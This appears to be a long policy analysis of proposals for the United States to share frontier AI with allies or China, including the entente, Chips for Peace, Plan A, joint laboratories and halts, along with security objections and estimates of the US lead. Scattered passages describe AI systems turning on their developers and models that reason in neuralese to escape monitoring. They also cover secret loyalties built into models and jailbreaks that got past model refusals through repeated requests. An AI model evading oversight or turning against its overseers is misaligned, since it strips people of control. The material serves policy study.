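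AI may also endanger the country that has it. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project grants that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. But he thinks advanced AI would be far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to go off by itself, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who made them. Someone might also use a superintelligent system to become a dictator at home, which a president could not do with nuclear weapons.

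If Kokotajlo is right, Kroenig's account is incomplete for AI, because it covers only the harm a superpower suffers when others acquire the technology. A superpower in danger from its own systems would have a reason to slow down even if that reduced its lead, and might offer a rival something in return for slowing down too. That danger alone does not justify offering frontier models, since each new holder could also lose control of them. It is a better argument for mutual limits and for sharing methods of control.

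Kokotajlo's preferred analogy for such cooperation is the Second World War, when the United States sent supplies to the Soviet Union and the two countries' staffs planned operations together, although they had been hostile shortly before. The example shows that rivals can work closely against a danger they both recognise. But he acknowledges that the Americans were trying to keep the Manhattan Project secret and that the Soviet Union was spying on it throughout.

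## Which proposals would have the United States share its AI, and in return for what?

Most published proposals for sharing American AI follow the historical pattern, in which the United States lets its friends use the technology and stays ahead. Plan A instead proposes that Washington publish the methods behind frontier models and let Chinese companies catch up, in return for a joint limit on how fast anyone builds stronger models.

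### A coalition of democracies

The best-known plan for sharing AI with allies is the "entente" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The resulting lead would give them military superiority, and they would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support for the coalition and its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and took the same benefits as everyone else.

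Amodei returned to the coalition in June 2026, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His company, Anthropic, starts from the same premise. Its *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in developing AI and can keep their advantage largely by deciding not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

The United States would give up little under the entente. Recipients would get the benefits of AI but not necessarily the means to build it, and the United States would accept no limit on its own development. These terms also give little protection against a dangerous race. China would have no reason to stop competing until it had fallen hopelessly behind, and until then the coalition would be developing AI as fast as it could.

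In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) asks more of the United States. Members of his proposed framework would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The shared benefits are meant to compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and controls on chips and cloud computing are meant to stop a country that refuses to regulate from overtaking those that do.

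Developers would test frontier models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as help with designing a pathogen, and the framework would cover only models that have them. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. An international body would write the standards and inspect member states, which would also assess one another. Each state would apply the rules to its own companies.

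The countries that stand to gain most from AI would have to contribute to the benefits, and the recipients would help choose those benefits. O'Keefe suggests cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, support for local expertise, and cash. He wants the offer to be generous, partly because many poorer countries think the nuclear agency's programmes fell short of their promises, and partly because China may offer its technology with fewer conditions.

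The framework relies on the threat of expulsion to enforce its rules. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so a country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models. Washington would also lose some freedom. O'Keefe expects members to want formal procedures that restrain the most powerful states from acting alone. Such procedures would have to prevent actions like the order that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026.

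O'Keefe also identifies the main weakness of his plan, which is that a country could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but are of little use to a defector. Hosted access would be of little use to a defector but does less to strengthen the recipient, whereas chips would strengthen the recipient but remain useful if it defected. Reserved computing capacity in an American or allied data centre might be a reasonable compromise, because the recipient could count on a fixed amount for as long as it stayed in the agreement.

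He leaves open whether China could join. He notes that it has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe and is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, losing access to American chips will be a much weaker threat, and China could supply chips to other countries that the coalition had expelled.

Dennis and colleagues give three reasons why governments might share the benefits of AI: to support economic development, to give poorer countries more control over the technology they use, and to pursue geopolitical aims, such as bringing states into an agreement on AI. Benefit sharing is a trade only when the aim is geopolitical, and the recipient must then value the offer more than what it gives up. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they would lose little by promising not to build frontier models, and a modest offer might persuade them. China would lose a great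 deal by promising the same, and none of the coalition plans offers it anything of comparable value.

### The terms of Plan A

Plan A is an attempt to make China such an offer. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year story running to 2040. Their organisation's previous scenario, AI 2027, had reached a large audience that included Vice President Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI 2027 was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, the American government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors think they really would, including by trying to cheat.

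The authors are trying to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. They fear that AI companies will get there by having AI systems do the research that produces still better AI systems, a process that could speed up until nobody understood or controlled it. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 in this story if nobody acts, and in 2040 under the plan. (The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.)

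Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- buy time, by banning the runaway automation of AI research;
- publish nearly everything about how companies train their models;
- spread AI broadly, so that companies in several countries reach the frontier;
- keep the progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal does not start an even faster race.

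Kokotajlo says that slowing down and publishing the research will let other companies and countries catch up by themselves, so he proposes no separate programme for spreading AI.

Little changes in Plan A's scenario until 2029. Congress passes a modest AI transparency law, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president wants to slow down but fears that China would continue and gain a dangerous advantage, so he or she proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. Plan A presents this as believable because Chinese leaders would share many of the same fears and would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them, according to Alexander (2026) in *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander contributed some of the plan's writing but gives only his own opinion of it.

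Both countries then declare where their chips are, and all new training stops for about six months while they negotiate. Training resumes in data centres that both governments can inspect, and each government can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but their models' capabilities are now capped, and the two countries raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount.

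In the mid-2030s, governments stop raising the capabilities of their AI models. By then the models are about as good as the best human experts in every field, and much cheaper and faster. Governments keep them in guarded data centres and set very large numbers of them to work on alignment. The pause has no fixed end and can last as long as alignment remains unsolved.

This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors expect otherwise. During the pause, the economy roughly doubles every year, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a public dividend. Growth that fast could restart the rivalry. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The deal therefore also caps growth at one doubling a year,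 so a bargain that began with AI training would end up regulating much of the economy in both countries.

### What Plan A would publish and what it would keep secret

*AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes a publication rule called total research transparency, under which companies would reveal nearly all their code, algorithms, experiments and training runs as the work happened. Data centres that run finished models for customers would not publish the customers' conversations. Research and training would take place in separate data centres, where the public could see almost everything. Anyone could also buy computing time in a research centre, examine half-trained models and run experiments on them, with the same access as a frontier company's own staff.

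Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers who train the models, and so would much of the training data. Each research centre could send out only about one megabyte of information per second in total, which is enough for text and code but would make a large model very slow to copy. Customers everywhere could use the models through hosted access.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' two main reasons for withholding weights. A secret project could use a stolen or published model to automate its research, and the authors think it might then get from expert-level AI to superintelligence in only two months. Anyone holding the weights can also easily remove a model's safeguards, which could help terrorists design biological weapons.

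Plan A would publish AI methods straight away, whereas the coalition plans would share products and access first, and methods last or never. These methods are the algorithmic insights worth most to China, so publishing them under present conditions would be close to giving up the American lead.

The American lead would be worth much less under the plan anyway. American companies are ahead by months, and the ceiling would hold them at an agreed level for years. During that time, a Chinese or European company with enough compute could use the published methods to train its own model to the same level, without needing a copy of an American one. In the AI Futures Project's story, dozens of companies around the world do this.

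Even full publication would probably leave the leaders with some advantage. The transparency plan very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under this rule. Much of the rest consists of large datasets, which are harder to pass on than an idea for a better design. The plan estimates that 47% would leak even if researchers and computers were kept inside a security perimeter and only edited reports were published, mostly because researchers would go home remembering what they had learned. Forbidding them to leave or communicate at all would bring the figure down to 14%. These estimates come from people who acknowledge that they are not security experts.

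American companies would learn from Chinese research too. The AI Futures Project imagines a Chinese company in 2031 getting promising results with a model that keeps learning while people use it. Everyone sees the results at once. American regulators consider the method dangerous because such a model could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and both countries end up banning the method. Today, the American government might not learn of such a discovery until a Chinese company released the product.

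Under the deal, the United States would give up its lead and its companies' trade secrets. In return, it would get verifiable limits on Chinese AI, a continuous view of Chinese research, and time to solve alignment. China would accept inspectors and a ceiling on its AI, but it would gain American methods and no longer have to fear falling behind.

Other countries join later and have much less say. They follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI alone. That seems too dismissive, given that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all make things the chip supply depends on.

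On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said he regretted a story in which nothing important happens until China signs. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so he expects that slowing American companies would slow them too. Under this version, China would at first have less to copy, and the sharing would come later.

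### The case for spreading AI widely

Plan A would favour wide diffusion even if China did not demand it. One of its arguments is that diffusion would give companies less reason to race each other. An AI company's main protection against competitors is knowing how to train better models than they do. If every discovery became public immediately, a company would gain much less by rushing to make one.

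The transparency plan illustrates this with a safety problem. Many current models work through a task in written steps, which people can read to check what the model is doing. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead, which researchers call neuralese, might be more capable but would be much harder to monitor. Many researchers would prefer to avoid such models, but each company has a reason to work on them in case a competitor succeeds first. With full publication, each company could see that nobody else was trying and would have to share any advantage it gained by starting.

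The argument is weaker without the ceiling, because publication can help sustain a slowdown but is unlikely to cause one. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and many others used it to go faster. Publishing every frontier method without a ceiling would probably bring more companies into the race and push them to compete on the size of their data centres. Plan A is meant to prevent this by also regulating compute, and by steering companies away from new algorithms and towards larger training runs, which inspectors can measure.

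The second argument is about power. Kokotajlo expects that whoever controls the best AI systems will increasingly control everything else. He calls several companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because that country's government could take them all over. If similarly good systems existed in many countries, companies would have to compete for customers, and people whose government used AI for propaganda could turn to a foreign model. Published training records would also make it much harder for a company or government to build a secret loyalty into a model, such as one that made it quietly favour one candidate when millions of voters asked it about an election.

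This argument is strong for Indians and Brazilians, whose countries would otherwise depend on American or Chinese systems. It appeals less to officials in Washington, because the power would collect in the United States. Kokotajlo answers that Americans should worry about who within the United States would hold that power, and that foreign competitors would provide some protection against the dictatorship at home that he fears. American voters may find this more persuasive than the administration does.

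The remaining argument is that sharing would let more people work on safety. Only a small fraction of the people able to do alignment research can now study the newest models and the evidence about them, because most of the rest work at universities, nonprofits or less advanced companies. Officials who want to regulate a frontier company have to rely heavily on that company's own experts, who have a conflict of interest. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI released details only gradually. Kokotajlo points out that under Plan A, outside scientists could have examined the whole incident.

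In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) supports this argument from experience. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and had just spent months preparing a public report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. The evaluators had to send the companies specific questions, each with an obvious connection to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but they couldn't ask for a detailed description of its training. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the full evidence. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

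Publication would let outsiders look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. It would also simplify enforcement. Regulators would not need to define every forbidden practice precisely, because researchers at rival companies would have the expertise to spot violations as they happened and a motive to report them.

Cotra acknowledges that Washington would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. A footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that much of the remaining lead is in compute, and that Plan A would probably shrink that part too. Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement in which independent auditors examine the companies from inside.

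China would learn far less under such audits, because an auditor can report that a company follows a rule without revealing how it trains its models. The deal could therefore preserve the slowdown while preventing most of the diffusion. Washington would give up less, but Beijing would have less reason to agree. Friedman argues that Washington is least likely to accept the concessions most likely to win over China.

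*Plan A* acknowledges some drawbacks. If companies had to publish every embarrassing test result, they might run fewer tests that could embarrass them. Published methods would also reach secret projects. Its authors accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they expect leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to disagree. But Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, loved the plan's push for transparency and diffusion, though he did not agree with everything in it. He contrasted that push with an idea of safety that reserves frontier models for laboratories, governments and chosen partners, which is roughly what Washington has been building since June 2026.

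### Joint laboratories and a trade in chips

One proposal, published in Lawfare, would have the United States and China build AI together in a joint laboratory. Each country's scientists would learn a great deal from the other's, including practical skills that rarely appear in papers, and neither government could take that knowledge back even if both guarded the weights. In return, each government would see the other's work from the inside and have less reason to fear a surprise, provided neither was running a better laboratory in secret. The rest of the world would gain less than under Plan A. The two governments would together control the most powerful AI, which is close to the concentration of power that Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

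Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests a simpler exchange. The United States would give up its chip controls, and China would work with it to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Ending the controls would at least give China something it has asked for. China would presumably have to restrict the powerful models that its companies now publish for anyone to download.

Timing would be a problem for this trade because China could stockpile chips within a year or two, while the United States would need China to restrain its companies for much longer. If China broke its promise, Washington could respond only by refusing further sales. The chips may also be worth less to Beijing than they were in 2022, judging by the poor sales of the H20 and the H200, though Beijing might value the newest chips more.

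Other proposals involve more countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person can. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. The plan resembles the atomic authority the United States proposed in 1946, and it would require a similar sacrifice. American companies would have to stop their most advanced work, and the United States would own a share of the result instead of nearly all of it.

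A blueprint from researchers at the University of Oxford describes a multinational project in which countries pool their resources to develop advanced AI. If the United States took part, it would share methods with its partners and gain their money, energy and talent. If it stayed out and the project succeeded, the members would need American models less, and Washington could ask for less in return for access to them. So far, though, the countries that might join such a project have mostly asked for access to Mythos.

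### A halt without sharing

An agreement can limit an AI race without any transfer of technology. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the size of training runs, tracked chips and banned research towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

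Under this agreement, the United States would not have to publish its methods or help anyone catch up. China would still benefit, because the United States would stop building systems that might overpower it. But a halt preserves whatever gap exists when it begins, so China would have to accept being behind for as long as the halt lasted.

Plan A takes seriously the option of shutting everything down, which it calls Plan S, and its story includes a short shutdown during the negotiations of 2029. It recommends against a long halt mainly because it expects one to break down. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely two years. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too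 small for inspectors to find. If a deal is going to fail eventually, its members need to use the time to solve alignment, and Plan A says they need more capable AI to do that.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts this last point. He thinks people who use AI to work on alignment will probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway. But he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thought attempting it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to stop altogether.

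The two plans would require different concessions to China. A halt would let American companies keep their secrets but stop them from building better models. Plan A would let them continue slowly but give away most of their methods. The coalition plans would require neither concession, but they would not restrain China unless it joined or fell far behind.

| Proposal | What the United States would share | With whom | In exchange for | Could it withdraw? |
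|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | The benefits of powerful AI | A growing group of countries, with adversaries last | Support for the coalition; adversaries stop competing | Mostly yes |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Access to models, computing capacity, expertise, cash | Most states that accept the rules | Safety regulation at home and help with export controls | Access and payments, yes; delivered chips or weights, no |
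| Plan A | Training methods and research; hosted access to models | Everyone, including China | A joint ceiling, inspections and equal publication by China | Methods, no; access, yes |
| Joint US–China laboratory | Know-how and jointly built models | China | Chinese know-how and a view of Chinese work | Know-how, no |
| Mallaby's exchange | Advanced chips | China | A joint strategy against the spread of dangerous AI | Future sales only |
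| MAGIC | Control of frontier development and its benefits | Member states | A ban on advanced development elsewhere | Hardly, once members have learned the methods |
| Oxford blueprint, if the United States joined | Methods and resources | Participating countries | Money, energy and talent | Resources, partly; methods, no |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Nothing new; existing AI stays available | All members | A halt to dangerous advances, with checks | No new transfer to withdraw |

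## Why would security officials block a transfer?

A joint laboratory, an exchange of chips for restraint, and Plan A would each leave China with something it could keep if the deal broke down. American officials who license exports or work in intelligence would ask what China could do with it afterwards. These officials rarely publish their reasoning, so the most detailed arguments against a transfer come from AI companies, think tanks and government testers. Some of these arguments also apply to allies, because technology shared with them can reach a rival.

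### What helps China's economy also helps its army

Political scientists use the term relative gains for what a state gains compared with its rival. A Pentagon planner might oppose a deal that made the United States 10% richer if it also made China 20% richer, because China could spend the difference on weapons.

Security officials would worry more about transferring AI than soybeans or passenger aircraft, because soldiers and civilians can use the same model. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would notice no difference. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that the Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects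 a government that controls a model with a new military ability to deploy it within weeks. Better models would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

Hosted access reduces this problem but does not remove it. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a coding tool running on a model Anthropic hosted, to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four.

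China might also get more out of the same model than the United States would. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes Chinese policymakers as less interested in AGI than in putting AI into factories, hospitals and robots. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, expects China to be strongest at applying AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he imagines a slightly better American model answering questions in a data centre while a slightly worse Chinese one runs factories and pilots drones.

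One answer to security concerns is that the gains from AI do not stay in one country. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, note that open-weight models, which anyone can download, already create value on both sides of the Pacific. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. This is a reasonable argument about commerce, but it would not reassure someone worried about drones.

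China's gains relative to the United States matter less when both countries face the same disaster. An official who shares Kokotajlo's fear of losing control of AI should accept some Chinese gains in return for a lower risk. An official who thinks the danger is remote has no such reason to accept them, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement about sharing.

### What a recipient of a current model would hold

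The best public evidence of what a frontier model could do for an intelligence service comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete its test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with weak defences. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. It follows many cyber defence best practices, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family OpenAI introduced in June,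 failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results do not show what the public can do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

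How much these conditions matter depends on the form of sharing. A customer with hosted access would have to get past the safeguards, but a government with a copy of the weights could remove them. The institute's test is therefore a fairly good guide to the capabilities that government would have. Nobody has published a comparable test against alert defenders. Even so, the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

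China's models were well behind America's in cyber capabilities in the summer. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it excels at software security. A transfer would probably have given China a larger gain in July than it would in December.

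Supporters of sharing can answer that defenders need the same ability. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they fixed in all of 2025. This is a strong argument for giving allies access, since Washington wants their networks to be safe. The argument is weaker for China, because Chinese agencies could use the model to attack, and safer Chinese networks would be harder for American intelligence to enter.

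### Transfers that nobody can undo

Security officials can approve a transfer next year if they refuse it this year, but they cannot take back weights or training methods once they have shared them. Since nobody knows what the next models will be able to do, waiting has some value.

The safeguards inside a released model may offer little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

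Dodge and Hochberg treat Atoms for Peace as a warning, and infer from it that international frameworks for dual-use technology tend to spread it rather than restrain it. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that makes this comparison, with their editing.)

Models age quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A copy handed over today would be well behind the frontier in a year. The country that received it would lose its advantage over other countries but keep the dangerous abilities. A model that can break into a certain kind of network can keep doing so until someone repairs the network. Training methods stay useful longer than any single model, because researchers build on them.

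Washington's own conduct is harder for the officials to explain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government considered banning open weights over the summer and decided against it. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, which anyone in China can download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had reached Ergo's level about six months earlier. So the government tolerates the permanent transfer of capabilities to everyone, for nothing in return, once they are about six months old. Its objection must be mainly to giving away the newest ones.

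Waiting can also be risky, because if Chinese developers catch up by themselves, Washington will have nothing left to offer them. A refusal would then be as irreversible as a transfer.

### Leaks through friendly countries

A transfer to an ally is safe only if the ally's customs service, data centres and laboratories are secure. Efforts to prevent the diversion of restricted chips have a poor record. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers containing advanced American chips to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted chips were going.

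The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, a route that the November 2026 rule on remote access should narrow. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. He puts the budget of the Commerce Department's export control bureau for such work at about $50 million a year, which experts told him was too little.

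Models leak through distillation. Chinese laboratories open thousands of accounts under false names to distill models, and every foreign university or bank with hosted access makes it harder to tell these accounts from those of real customers. If an ally holds weights or training methods, spies could also steal them.

But most of these leaks do not depend on an intergovernmental deal. The smugglers bought servers through commercial channels, and the distillers used American companies' ordinary services. Refusing to give the British government a model would not stop either group. A deal might even reduce the leaks if Washington made better customs checks and stricter vetting of cloud customers a condition of access.

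The leaks explain only part of China's progress in AI. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Stopping every leak would slow China down, perhaps considerably, but the country would still have many of the world's best AI researchers.

### The lead as insurance

Like security officials, some people who worry mainly about accidents want to preserve the lead, because a country that is well ahead can stop to test a model or fix a fault and still be ahead. Anthropic makes this argument at length and adds that governments in a close race hesitate to regulate.

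Anthropic also argues that the Chinese developers who would be catching up are less careful. By its account, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

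Ordinary precautions need only a small lead. Alexander estimates that the American safety laws under discussion when he wrote would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of proposals might add another 1%. With both in force, if the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large. A real slowdown needs a much larger lead, because a country that is three months ahead can pause for only three months in total before its rival catches up.

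It is doubtful that anyone would use the lead to make time for safety work. Bessent has treated it as something to protect. American companies also race each other, so a national lead over Moonshot gives OpenAI no extra time if Anthropic is close behind. An agreed ceiling on both the United States and China could provide that time without a lead.

Anthropic argues that productive talks are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. That may well be true, but a government can always use this argument to postpone talks. If it has a six-month lead, for example, it can decide to wait until it has a one-year lead.

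### Two ways to break a treaty

An agreed ceiling is useful only if both sides keep to it. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit in May, describes two ways such agreements have failed.

A country can openly withdraw from a deal. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the tonnage of their battleships. For about a decade they built ships within those limits. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and it later began building without restriction, leaving the others with navies designed around rules that Japan no longer accepted.

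A country can also stay in an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret programme to develop the weapons it had renounced. R Street considers this worse than leaving, because the countries that kept the agreement did not expect the violation.

R Street argues that AI is exposed to both failures because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that violates it. Dodge and Hochberg go further and assert that China wants arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the terms. Their evidence is mainly China's record with trade agreements, which is relevant but rather indirect.

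Sharing technology makes both failures more harmful, because a cheater that has received weights or methods starts its secret programme further ahead.

The historical cases are less discouraging than they look. The naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so Japan remained bound until the end of 1936 and the other navies had some warning. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a good reason to insist on inspections but does not show that inspections cannot work.

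Loke and Casper also observe that researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets an agreed standard without trusting its maker. This would help with rules on open-weight models, but not with finding a model that someone had trained in secret. Whether inspectors could count chips and data centres instead is a separate technical question.

R Street would accept talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but would refuse any enforceable limit. That position protects the United States from being cheated, but it leaves the AI race unchanged.

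### How large is the lead?

Most of these arguments depend on how far ahead the United States is and how long it can stay ahead. Anthropic's paper makes the boldest claim, that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. In its favourable scenario, Chinese models don't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are a few months behind, cheaper, and spreading quickly through the Chinese economy and poorer countries.

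The claim rests mostly on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis finding that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, stop them from copying its models, and have the government help sell American AI abroad. The security argument could still be right, but evidence from people with less at stake would be more persuasive.

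Independent researchers usually measure the gap by taking the score of a trailing model and finding out when a leading model first reached it.

| Comparison | Gap | Date of the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
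| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, length of task | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Best Chinese open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) behind closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | November and December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) behind closed models | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |

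The Chinese and open-weight gaps overlap because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. The frontier models' lead seems to have shrunk. Through most of 2025, the AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is smaller than any gap Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025.

These numbers may understate the lead. Raschka counts only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so an official who has seen the unreleased American models might estimate a larger lead. Epoch AI estimated a lead of four months, but its average gap of eight index points would equal about seven months at the usual rate of progress. The two figures may differ because the frontier was moving unusually fast in early 2026.

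The choice of test also affects how large the gap between models appears. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all models with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the leading models can solve nearly everything on a test, the others look closer to them than they are. Kimi K3's low cyber score in July shows that a model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind in cyber, the field that most worries security officials.

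Still, none of these estimates puts the present gap close to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic's figure is a forecast of what stricter policies could achieve. The most important of those policies, the rule on remote access, was less than three weeks old at the start of December.

### What a few months are worth

If the US lead on public models is about three months, a copy of the best one would move China forward by about that much, and only once. Chinese developers would probably have matched it by the spring anyway. Alexander writes that most advances in one country soon spread to the other, or the other steals them. On this view, protecting such a lead would not justify refusing a serious deal.

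The advantage in compute is larger and should last longer. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. The observed gap between models is smaller, presumably because leaks and good Chinese research make up some of the difference. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He expects export controls to slow China in the near term, though they have also pushed it to build its own chip industry, which supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years.

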